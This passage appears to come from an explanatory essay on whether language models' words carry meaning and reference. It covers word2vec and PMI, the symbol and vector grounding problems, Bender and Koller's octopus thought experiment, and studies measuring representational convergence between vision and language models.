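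Another version of word2vec, called skip-gram, predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. In a common form of training, the network learns to tell real pairs of neighbouring words in the text from random pairs, with *k* random pairs for every real one. Each word has one vector as a target and another as a neighbour. To judge a pair, the network takes the dot product of the target's vector and the neighbour's vector, multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

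In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out what these dot products would be in a perfectly trained network. In the invented table, "dog" and "vet" are 2.4 times as common among real pairs as among random ones. With one random pair for every real pair, the odds that a "dog"–"vet" pair is real are therefore 2.4 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.4 is the pair's PMI. With *k* random pairs for every real one, the odds are 2.4/*k* to 1, and their logarithm is the PMI minus log *k*. Training pushes the dot product towards this value. The network thus approximates a table of PMI values, all lowered by the same amount, without being given one. It can't reproduce the table exactly, because a table for 10,000 words has 100 million entries and the two sets of vectors contain only 6 million numbers.

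Word2vec gives each word a single vector, so "mouse" has the same vector in Boleda's examples "a mouse ran" and "a mouse broke", even though the first suggests an animal and the second a device. Current language models start with one vector per word or word fragment, then adjust it to the context through self-attention, which replaces each vector with a weighted sum of the vectors in the passage. Suppose the first axis stands for animals and the second for devices, with "mouse" at (1, 1), "ran" at (2, 0) and "broke" at (0, 2). If "mouse" and the verb each get a weight of one half, "mouse" moves to (1.5, 0.5) next to "ran" and to (0.5, 1.5) next to "broke". A real model learns how to set the weights and repeats the procedure over many layers.

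Grindrod and colleagues regard these models as fundamentally distributional, because their vectors still come from patterns in text. They make an exception for the further training, often based on people's feedback, that developers give to chatbots. Text statistics alone may therefore not explain why a chatbot does well on a test of meaning.

### Opposites and associates

Antonyms are a well-known difficulty for word vectors. "Hot" and "cold" both describe soup, weather and hands, so their vectors end up close together, just as those of synonyms do. Copestake and Herbelot, in *Lexicalised compositionality*, would separate antonyms from synonyms by tracking which object each sentence is about. Synonyms apply to the same objects, but antonyms can't apply to the same object at the same time. For example, a cube can't rotate clockwise and anticlockwise at once. "Cat" and "dog" can't apply to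 the same object either, so Copestake and Herbelot add that antonyms must have very similar contexts. But they also expect "cat" and "dog" to have similar contexts, so their definition depends on a cut-off for similarity that they don't specify.

Early models had this problem, but it isn't inherent to the distributional method, because text contains plenty of clues that distinguish antonyms. "The soup was too hot, so she" is likely to continue with her blowing on it, and "The soup was too cold, so she" with her putting it back on the stove. A model that learns to continue whole passages has to treat "hot" and "cold" differently to predict well, while a model that only compares lists of neighbouring words does not.

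Word vectors can also fail to distinguish association from likeness. If a context is a whole article, "cow" and "milk" will have similar vectors because they occur in the same articles, although a cow is not like milk. If a context is only a word or two on either side, "cow" is more likely to end up near "goat", because both words fit in the same places in a sentence.

A single distance between two words can't show how they are related, whichever contexts are used to compute it. The distance between "lion" and "animal" is the same in both directions, but all lions are animals and not all animals are lions. One proposal is that a general word should occur in every context where a more specific word does. Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, cites the counterexample that "mane" is a likely neighbour of "lion" but not of "animal". He also reports that in competitions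 to find such pairs, the best systems supplemented their vectors with phrases like "animals such as lions". The information was in the text, but the early models lost it by reducing each pair of words to a distance. A current language model can use such phrases directly.

### Negation, quantifiers and truth

"A dog barked" and "no dog barked" contradict each other, but early models often left out very common words, and without "a" and "no" the two sentences are identical. A model that keeps every word but adds the word vectors together still gets the same total for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

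More elaborate models in the 2010s represented nouns as vectors and other words as operations on them. Emerson explains that linear operations, the simplest kind, can't express quantifiers such as "every" and "some". One way round this is to use an axis for every set of objects instead of every object, but then ten objects need 1,024 axes, and thirty need more than a billion.

These limits come from particular ways of combining words. Boleda writes in 2026 that newer models have largely overcome both the restriction to a single vector per word and the weakness in combining words. Her claim about combining words is a general one, for which she cites a 2019 paper, and she doesn't discuss negation or quantifiers separately. The distributional method itself doesn't prevent a model from learning them, since "no" and "every" affect which sentences people write next.

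Emerson also worried about representing a whole sentence with a single vector of fixed size. The number of sentences with different meanings grows exponentially with length, as when we extend "the dog chased the cat" with "which caught the mouse" and so on. A single vector eventually can't represent them all distinctly unless its numbers become extremely large or extremely precise. Current models have less of this problem because they keep a vector for each word or word fragment, so longer sentences get more vectors.

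Truth is harder to recover from text. On a traditional account, someone who understands a sentence knows which situations would make it true. Fodor and Lepore complained that similarity alone can't explain this. Emerson suggests representing a word by a region of space instead of a point, so that the word applies to whatever falls inside the region. But the distribution of words in text depends on what people say, which is often false and omits most of what is true. Harris pointed out that his test concerned how often a sentence occurs, and that the unusual sentence about the lawyer might well be true.

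Copestake and Herbelot imagine a collection of text without this drawback. A scene contains a black sphere that jiggles and a white cube that rotates. The collection consists of every true sentence that a small vocabulary allows:

| About the sphere | About the cube |
|---|---|
| A sphere jiggles | A cube rotates |
| A black sphere jiggles | A white cube rotates |
| An object jiggles | An object rotates |
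| A black object jiggles | A white object rotates |

Every context of "cube" is also a context of "object", but not the reverse, so the distributions reflect that every cube is an object. Copestake and Herbelot don't expect real text to show such neat relations. Copestake and Herbelot also have to know which sentences are about the same thing before they can work out which objects each word applies to.

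A language model can still learn from ordinary text that one sentence follows from another, or that a sentence fits a written description of a scene. Tests of this ability can mislead. Emerson reports that Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018 that a program could often tell whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, without seeing the first sentence. On one widely used test it was right 67 per cent of the time, whereas always giving the most common answer would have scored 34 per cent. The programs were early, but a newer one could exploit the same flaw. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can relate sentences to one another, not that it can tell whether a sentence is true of an actual situation that nobody has described to it.

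### Which cat?

Three sentences that each describe a sleeping cat could be about one cat, two or three, but an early model adds all three sentences to the same vector for "cat". Copestake and Herbelot note that the usual distributional models therefore can't tell individual things apart. A context-sensitive model has a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, so it can use names, pronouns and other clues to keep two cats in a story distinct.

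If a text describes two things in exactly the same way, no model can learn from that text alone to tell them apart. This limit is inherent in learning from text, though it may affect fewer cases than it seems to. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but botany books describe the two trees differently, so a model trained on those books might do better than he did.

A model can also distinguish two things even when the text doesn't determine which is which. The eight sentences about the scene have a symmetry, because swapping "sphere" with "cube", "black" with "white" and "jiggles" with "rotates" gives the same sentences in a different order. Copestake and Herbelot imagine a learner who can see the scene but doesn't know these words. She can work out that the sentences describe two things, but she might take the ones about the sphere to be about the cube. A second scene, which contains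 only a rotating black cube, lets her correct this. She knows that "rotates" describes the only movement there, and she can see that the cube in the first scene moves in the same way. The sentences about the second scene remove the symmetry, but she identifies the objects by looking.

Even a fluent speaker needs more than text to know what a sentence refers to on a particular occasion. Boleda gives the example of her own remark "The cat is sleeping", made on 14 November 2025 at 5.35 p.m. about a cat called Lola. Other people use the same words about other cats, so more such sentences don't help to identify Lola. Text that mentions Lola might help, but it would do so by describing part of the situation. Firth's context of situation would have included the cat herself. Boleda says that models trained on images and text can simulate reference to some extent, for instance by writing quite accurate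 captions, but she regards the problem as unresolved. Part of the difficulty is the symbol grounding problem, the question of how words defined only by other words could be about anything.

### Evidence of meaning, or meaning itself?

The distributional hypothesis supports two different claims. The weak claim is that a word's distribution is evidence of its meaning. People use "vet" near "dog" partly because of what the words mean, so we can infer the meanings from how people use them. Boleda describes distributional semantics as reverse engineering in this sense. The strong claim is that a word's distribution determines its meaning, or is its meaning. Sahlgren, in the *Italian Journal of Linguistics*, argues that distributional representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning, given the assumptions of the distributional approach, which an externalist would not accept.

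The high correlations with people's judgements support the weak claim, but they don't help us choose between it and the strong one, because we would expect them whether distribution constitutes meaning or only reflects it.

The strong claim is a form of structuralism about words, so Twin Earth is a problem for it too. In 1750, people on the two planets would have written the same texts about different liquids. Copestake and Herbelot similarly observe that if tigers turned out to be Martian robots, the distribution of "tiger" would not change much.

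The strong claim also brings back the worry about holism, because any new text changes the distributions of some words. Grindrod and colleagues tested this by building two small language models and adding more text to see what changed. They argue that communication depends on the distances between words, not on their absolute positions, and that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. If they are right, the strong claim allows meanings to be stable enough for people to understand one another. But they set aside the question of whether distribution determines meaning.

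In Copestake and Herbelot's more modest account, distribution connects words that a person has learned only through language with words she can already apply to things. Someone who has never seen an aardvark can learn from a book that it is a burrowing animal that eats ants, as long as she knows what ants are.

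## Can a system trained only on text refer to things?

A reader who knows what ants are can learn from a book that aardvarks eat them, but a program trained only on text doesn't start out knowing what ants are. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated this difficulty by imagining someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads her only to more characters she doesn't know, a process Harnad called a merry-go-round. She could learn which characters tend to define which others, but it is hard to see how she could ever discover that one of them stands for ants.

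### From Searle's room to Harnad's dictionary

Harnad built on a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to put together replies. His answers are so good that the people outside think someone in the room speaks Chinese, though he doesn't understand a word of it. A computer also only follows instructions, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

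Harnad kept Searle's idea that someone can manipulate symbols by their shapes without knowing what they mean, but he asked the narrower question of how the symbols inside a rule-based program could stand for things, whether or not the program understood anything. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Searle was concerned with understanding, and he aimed his argument at neural networks as well as rule-based programs. The symbol grounding problem is how a program's symbols could have a meaning that doesn't depend on people reading it into the output.

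Harnad thought the problem had a solution. A neural network could learn to recognise horses and stripes from sensory input, and the system could attach the symbols "horse" and "stripes" to those abilities. It could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". On his view, a description can ground a new symbol if the symbols in it are already grounded, but the first symbols have to be grounded through the senses.

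### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and sends the answers itself.

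Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the form of an utterance and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn what utterances mean, a system has to learn how their forms relate to speakers' intentions and to the things those intentions concern.
2. A model trained only on text receives only forms.
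3. A system can't learn how forms relate to something else from data that contain only forms.
4. Therefore, a model trained only on text can't learn what utterances mean.

They draw the same conclusion about reference, since the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. They also predict that the octopus will eventually give itself away. If an islander invents a coconut catapult and asks for advice on building it, or needs help fighting off a bear, the octopus will have nothing useful to say.

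The prediction about catapults has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version of the story the islanders may never notice the change. Many English speakers couldn't help much with a catapult either, though they know what a coconut is. But the argument about reference doesn't depend on the prediction, because an octopus that gave perfect advice would still have learned everything it knew from signals on a cable.

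The computer scientist Anders Søgaard noticed a small loophole in the story. The octopus experiences the same passage of time as the islanders, and perhaps the same weather. If one signal arrives almost only in the early morning and another almost only when the sea is rough, the octopus could guess that they relate to mornings and storms. That would give it a few links between words and the world, but a model that receives its text in no particular order would lack even these.

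### What true statements can teach

In 2021 William Merrill and colleagues used mathematics to study the limits of learning from form. They gave their imaginary learner far better data than any real text provides. It can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. Programmers sometimes state such equalities in their code, for instance by asserting that a variable equals 4 at a certain point.

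The learner first builds a representation of each expression, and it may ask any finite number of questions to do so. It is then given a context and must decide, using only the representations of two expressions, whether they have the same value in that context. Merrill and colleagues say that the learner *emulates* the meanings in a class of languages if it always succeeds for every language in the class.

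This is possible if each expression has the same value in every context, as in arithmetic. The learner lists all possible expressions in a fixed order and represents each one by the first expression on the list that has the same value. If "4" comes before every other expression equal to 4, "2 + 2" and "1 + 3" both get the representation "4". To compare two expressions, the learner only has to check whether their representations are identical.

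If values can vary with context, there are languages for which no learner can succeed. As a simplified example, suppose the contexts are numbered, and "blick" is true in every context in language A but only up to context 5,000 in language B. A learner that studies language A and stops after asking about the first 5,000 contexts would have got the same answers in language B, so it represents "blick" the same way in both. It will therefore give the same verdict about context 5,001, which must be wrong for one of the languages. It could ask about more contexts, but wherever it stops, there is another language in which "blick" becomes false just afterwards.

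The theorem requires one learner to succeed perfectly in every context and on every language in the class, however odd. It doesn't rule out a model doing well on the languages people actually speak. In 2022 Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen reached a more hopeful result about such languages. People seldom say something that follows from what they have just said. If speakers always avoided such redundancy, a model that had perfectly learned the probabilities of their sentences would contain enough information to work out which sentences follow from which.

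Both results are about relations among expressions. The learner that succeeds at arithmetic can determine that "2 + 2" and "1 + 3" have the same value, but it would get the same answers if we shuffled the values as Putnam shuffled the dog, the cat and the truck. So the positive result doesn't show that a learner can find out what its expressions refer to. The negative result doesn't show that a lack of contact with things causes the failure, because the learner fails even at deciding whether two expressions have the same value.

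### Relying on structure

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the assumption that meaning must involve a relation to something outside language. They hold that meaning comes from conceptual role, which they define by the relations among a system's internal states. On this view, we can't tell whether a model's words are meaningful from its architecture, training data or training task. We have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. The fact that the octopus has only ever received signals wouldn't tell us whether those signals mean anything to it.

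On this account the octopus could have much of the meaning of "coconut". Its internal states might connect coconuts with palm trees, hard shells and milk, and it might infer that a coconut would make a good missile. But Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as optional and don't explain how the word could refer to actual coconuts, so they don't refute Bender and Koller's claim about reference.

Søgaard goes further and argues that a learner can recover reference from text. People tend to mention together the things they experience together. Ramidi and Scharp quote his example of someone describing a hiking trip, who is likely to use words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping". The arrangement of words in a model's space should therefore resemble the arrangement of things in people's experience. If the resemblance is close and the arrangement is irregular enough, there is only one good way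 to match words with things.

Søgaard illustrates this with a radio that has a language model and a single-pixel camera. From talk programmes, the radio learns that people use "violet" and "purple" in similar ways, and "yellow" and "turquoise" in rather different ones. Eventually its colour words have nearly the same structure as the colours its camera detects. It can then work out which word goes with which colour without anyone pointing to a sample. He allows an exception if the colours are spaced perfectly evenly, since several matches would then be equally good, as with the twelve arrangements of the hue circle.

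There is evidence that the structures resemble each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues, who tested whether language models' representations of places contained geographical information. Using these representations, the researchers could predict coordinates and whether two countries share a border better than chance, and larger models gave better results. Søgaard compared a language model trained only on text with a vision model trained only on photographs. He used a small number of known pairs of words and images to fit a linear map from one space to the other, then tested it on new images. The right word was among the 100 closest of 79,059 candidates in 68 per cent of cases, compared with about one in 790 by chance. However, he needed the known pairs to find the map, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have found it from the two structures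 alone.

Søgaard's radio can compare its words with colours because its camera responds to colours. The octopus has only words, so even a perfect match would not let it make that comparison. Someone who had both the octopus's word space and a set of photographs might be able to match them, but the match would only be evidence of what the words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Newman's objection and deny that a match is enough for reference. They also ask why a system has one coherent network of words rather than any of the countless others that would be just as coherent. They think some connection with the world must explain why the network suits it, unless the fit is a miraculous coincidence.

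Twin Earth is a problem here too. Suppose its islanders exchange messages identical to those on Earth, but about a different species of fruit that looks and tastes like a coconut. An octopus on their cable could end up in the same internal states as the one on Earth, even though it learned from people talking about a different fruit.

### Inheriting reference from speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models' words may refer because of where those words came from. They rely on the externalist tradition of Putnam and Saul Kripke. In one of Kripke's examples, all that many people believe about Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. Kripke thought that these people are still talking about Peano when they use his name, because they learned it through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. If a name referred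 to whoever fitted a speaker's beliefs, they would be talking about Dedekind.

In a contrasting case from Putnam, an ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never had anything to do with Churchill, and Putnam denied that the line depicts him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model's words are more like the name "Peano" than like the ant's line. The model learned "Peano" from texts by people who used the name for Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's word to refer to him too.

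If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, both octopuses refer. The one on Earth refers to coconuts because it took the word from people who ate coconuts, and its double refers to the other fruit. Neither has to know what the fruit looks like, just as Putnam could refer to elms without being able to tell them from beeches. Bender and Koller's argument is about whether the octopus can *learn* how words relate to things. Mandelkern and Linzen can answer that its words could relate to things without the octopus having learned how. The structure of its internal states does not secure the reference either, and the octopus could have quite mistaken beliefs about coconuts and still refer to them.

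It is hard to say what counts as taking over a word. An echo repeats words without referring to anything. Kripke required a person who learns a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to her pet aardvark has not inherited the reference to the emperor. It isn't obvious that an octopus copying signals, or a language model predicting words, has such an intention.

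The main objection in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* is that LLMs lack intentions. The same expression can have many interpretations, and according to the paper, only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes can determine which is correct. If a person says she is going to the bank, for example, her intention determines whether she means the riverbank or the building. The paper argues that language models lack such attitudes because text gives them no information about the things words stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen dispute that premise. A critic would do better to argue that models lack intentions for some other reason, for instance because they don't have goals of their own.

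Coelho Mollo and Millière note that most of a model's sentences are new, so we can't explain their meaning by finding the person who first wrote them. These sentences differ from a photocopied letter, which means what its writer meant. Mandelkern and Linzen's account applies to words, so on that account a new sentence would have to get its meaning from its words and how they combine.

### Functions acquired in training

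Coelho Mollo and Millière ask Harnad's question about systems that use lists of numbers, called embeddings, instead of symbols. A language model changes its embeddings by arithmetic alone, and the vector grounding problem is how those embeddings could refer to things without depending on anyone's interpretation. They argue that some of the confusion comes from researchers using "grounding" for five different connections.

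| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The same system's representations of how dogs look, sound or feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The understanding of "dog" that two people reach in a conversation |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, for example in a database |

They hold that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect a word to further representations, which raise the same question. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) rejects their solution but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

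The claim about sensorimotor grounding is surprising, since such grounding was Harnad's solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the claim with another thought experiment, in which millions of people receive brain implants at birth that record everything they see, hear and do. A neural network then learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of kicking, but, like a language model, it would have learned all this from records of other people's dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings contain much more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree.

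In their view, an internal state refers to something if (1) it carries information about that thing and (2) the system acquired the state, through selection or learning, because carrying that information was useful. The second condition comes from teleosemantics and makes it possible for a state to misrepresent something.

A language model can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such a chain of testimony. In 2026 they added that a model differs substantially from living creatures because it depends entirely on other people's testimony. A person who reads about uranium can already refer to many other things that she has seen and touched.

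For the second condition, they rely mainly on the further training that developers give chatbots. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question by standards that include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the developers use its predictions to adjust the chatbot. Whether an answer about uranium is true depends on uranium, not on text. If an internal state survives this training because it carries information that helps the chatbot give true answers, then carrying that information has become its function, and a false answer fails to meet a standard outside language.

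More tentatively, they suggest that learning to predict text could sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a model on written lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They found that its internal states encoded the positions of the pieces and affected which moves it predicted. Tracking the board helps to predict the next move, so training could have selected these states because they track the board. A game is a favourable case, though, because the rules and the list of moves determine the whole position, while text about coconuts leaves out a great deal about them.

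On this account, whether the octopus refers depends on how it learned. If its only measure of success was predicting the next signal, its internal states may have no function that involves coconuts. But if it answers the islanders for a year and they correct it whenever it says something false about the island, the states that help it avoid correction will have a history that involves coconuts, even though it still has not seen one.

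Cojocariu objects that teleosemantics gained credibility by explaining how animals feed and flee. A frog's state helps it catch an actual fly, whereas training selects a language model's states because they produce adequate language. On this view, the model is connected to the world only through its human raters. Cojocariu also argues that no purely verbal test could distinguish a grounded system from one that is just very good at language.

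People borrow their connection with uranium too, so borrowing is not a fatal objection on its own. Another problem is that raters reward answers they *believe* to be true. If they all think that goldfish forget everything within seconds, training will favour a model that agrees with them. The function of the model's states might therefore be to track the facts about goldfish, or to track what people think about goldfish. The two coincide whenever the raters are right, so the training history may not determine which function the states have, as in the dispute about the frog. Either function would connect the model with something outside text, but the model's false answer about goldfish would be an error only if the function is to track the facts.

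Readers who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary thought the account made reference too easy. One compared a language model to a thermometer, which correlates with temperature without understanding it. Another pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple automatic controllers, such as thermostats, to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that some simple devices represent things, because they don't claim that a system with meaningful states understands anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the final version of their argument, addresses only whether a model's states and outputs can be about things independently of how people interpret them.

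### An octopus with a camera

Bender and Koller anticipated that someone might add images. They imagined giving a model large collections of text and photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which photographs. They thought the model would still be unable to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

Ramidi and Scharp disagree, and describe how an octopus with a camera could learn what the islanders are talking about:

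1. It takes many photographs and computes embeddings for them.
2. It computes embeddings for the islanders' words from their messages.
3. It tries out transformations between the two spaces until it finds one that makes their structures match.
4. It uses the match to identify which words go with things in its photographs.
5. It applies the same transformation to "coconut" and produces a picture of a coconut, though it has never seen one.

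The last step is like identifying Shea's unlabelled dot on the map of England. Experiments would have to show whether the third step works without any known pairs. It will probably be harder if the camera photographs little of what the islanders talk about. For example, an octopus that photographs only fish and coral would have to match them with talk about palm trees and bears.

Ramidi and Scharp say that the method works if the octopus already knows what the embeddings in one of the spaces refer to. The photographs are connected to the world because light from actual objects produced them, and the matching extends this connection to the words. The structural match therefore transfers reference from one space to another but does not create it. On Twin Earth, a camera would photograph the other fruit, and the same structural match would link "coconut" to that fruit. The octopus is also no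 longer trained only on text, so its success would not refute Bender and Koller's original claim.

That claim does not cover many current models, for the same reason. Some learn from captioned images, so their developers have supplied the links that the octopus has to find. Others use tools or receive feedback on whether their answers are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless deny that images or a robot body automatically provide reference. In 2023 they argued that CLIP, a model that learns to pair images with captions, has no obvious function that concerns anything beyond the images and captions. The contrast between CLIP and chatbots seems too sharp. A caption that mentions a dog is usually the right one because there was a dog in front of the camera, which is as much a fact about the world as anything a rater checks.

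Coelho Mollo and Millière make a stronger point about robots. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a robot carries them out. The robot's successes and failures don't change the language model, so they can't give its states new functions. By contrast, Hill and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a virtual room, where it learned that an unfamiliar object was called a "dax" and got a reward for picking up the right one. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's word "dax" referred to the object. They also think some recent robot models are better candidates for reference than SayCan, because their training combines images, language and movement, and selects internal states that help the robot act successfully.

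A model could refer to things without sorting them into the categories people use. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's unusual training might give its states partly or wholly alien contents. For instance, a state that researchers label "dog" might stand for a category that includes dogs, leads and kennels, because treating them alike helped the model predict text.

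## How closely do learned representations agree?

If a model's "dog" state also stood for leads and kennels, the model would probably place dogs closer to leads than a person would. Researchers can look for such differences by giving two systems the same items and comparing how each arranges them. They have done this with many models, with people and with brains. The agreement they find depends heavily on how they measure it.

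### Two ways to score a match

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed in 2008, correlates the distances between all pairs of items in one system with the corresponding distances in another, much as Laakso and Cottrell did when comparing colour networks. Researchers often correlate the ranks of the distances rather than the distances themselves, in which case a score of 1 means that both systems put the pairs in the same order from closest to farthest apart.

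For example, we can compare system A, which has dog at (0, 0), wolf at (1, 0), cat at (0, 2) and truck at (5, 5), with a system E that has dog at (0, 0), wolf at (2, 0), cat at (0, 1) and truck at (10, 10).

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in E | Rank in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| dog–cat | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| wolf–cat | 2.24 | 3 | 2.24 | 3 |
| cat–truck | 5.83 | 4 | 13.45 | 5 |
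| wolf–truck | 6.40 | 5 | 12.81 | 4 |
| dog–truck | 7.07 | 6 | 14.14 | 6 |

The usual formula for a rank correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*N*(*N*² − 1)), where *N* is the number of pairs and *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Four of the six ranks differ by 1, so *S* is 4 and the score is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score leaves out most of the table. For each item, we find the *k* nearest neighbours in each system and calculate the share that the two systems have in common. The score is the average of these shares. With *k* = 1, dog is the nearest neighbour of wolf and of cat in both A and E. But dog's nearest neighbour is wolf in A and cat in E, and truck's is cat in A and wolf in E. Two of the four items match, so the score is 0.5.

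With *k* = 2, the score rises to 1 because, in both systems, each animal's two nearest neighbours are the other two animals, and truck's are cat and wolf. The score reflects that both systems keep the animals together, but not their disagreement about which animal is most like a dog. A larger *k* makes the test easier to pass, and it also increases chance agreement. Among *n* items, chance agreement is *k*/(*n* − 1), which here is one third for *k* = 1 and two thirds for *k* = 2.

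### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. Its main evidence is the nearest-neighbour score. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and models that learn from either are recovering the structure of that world.

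Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using the ten nearest neighbours of each photograph. They also tested the models on 19 classification tasks. The models that did well on more of these tasks agreed more closely with one another than the weaker models did.

A language model can't take a photograph as input, so "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares vision and language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, it finds the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to the image's own caption in the language model. The score is based on how many of those captions belong to those ten images. Because nobody knows in advance which layers to compare, the paper tries every pair and keeps the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text got higher scores, and the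 relationship was roughly linear.

But the highest score was only about 0.16. On average, the two models shared 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain. Some of the gap comes from the captions, which omit much of what is in a picture. More detailed captions raised the scores.

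Huh and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like RSA, uses every pair of items. It takes a table of similarities for each system, adjusts both tables for their averages, and calculates the cosine between them. CKA showed only a weak trend. They preferred the nearest-neighbour score partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

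The researchers know from the captions which text goes with which image, so these results are evidence about whether the structures agree. They don't show that the agreement is enough to determine a single pairing of texts with images.

### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can score higher without agreeing more. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons for this.

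Longer embeddings can raise CKA scores even when two systems are unrelated. We can calculate the simplest version of CKA by taking the covariance of every unit in one system with every unit in the other, squaring each covariance and adding up the squares. In unrelated systems, some covariances will by chance be slightly above zero and others slightly below. Because squares are never negative, these chance covariances add up instead of cancelling out, and longer embeddings produce more of them. Testing more items reduces the problem, but some of the embeddings in this comparison had eight times as many numbers as there were items.

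The other reason is the search for the best pair of layers. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs, while models with 24 and 80 layers have 1,920. The highest of 1,920 scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 288, even if every score is due to chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each image had a random caption, and calculating the scores again. They repeated this many times, searching for the best pair of layers each time, and found a threshold that chance scores exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. A score at or below the threshold became 0, and any other score became

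(score − threshold)/(1 − threshold).

Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.20/0.90, or 0.22, for the small model and 0.10/0.70, or 0.14, for the larger one, so the larger model no longer scores higher.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of captioned images as Huh and colleagues. It lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. This score is much less vulnerable because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and items, not on the length of the embeddings.

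Further tests suggested that the models' representations matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, which they present as a refinement of the Platonic one, that models converge only on which items are near each other. They claim only to have found little evidence of global convergence, which is reasonable because a correlation of 0.45 is well below 0.86 but still above zero.

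### Enlarging the comparison set

Models may agree about neighbours partly because the collection being searched is small. A collection of 1,024 images may contain only a few cars, so a vision model and a language model can both place the other cars nearest to a given car because nothing else is similar. In a collection of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbours for a car may be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be captions that mention the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by searching for neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections.

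| Size of collection | Score with *k* = 10 | Score with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which would be less than one in a million, but it means the two models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. In the examples that Koepke and colleagues inspected, most matches in the larger collections were near-copies of the original item that they had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

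The score held steady when *k* grew with the collection, at one neighbour for every hundred items. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours. Two models can share many of these if both put cars with cars and birds with birds, even if they disagree about which cars are most alike. The original experiment used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about one in a hundred. Koepke and colleagues conclude that it measured agreement about broad categories, and that the neighbourhoods that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction were just as coarse.

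Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of vision models and pairs of language models in the same large collections, to check whether the score fell simply because tiny differences between any two models matter more in a crowded collection. These pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Models of the same kind therefore share fine detail, and agreement collapses mainly between vision and language models.

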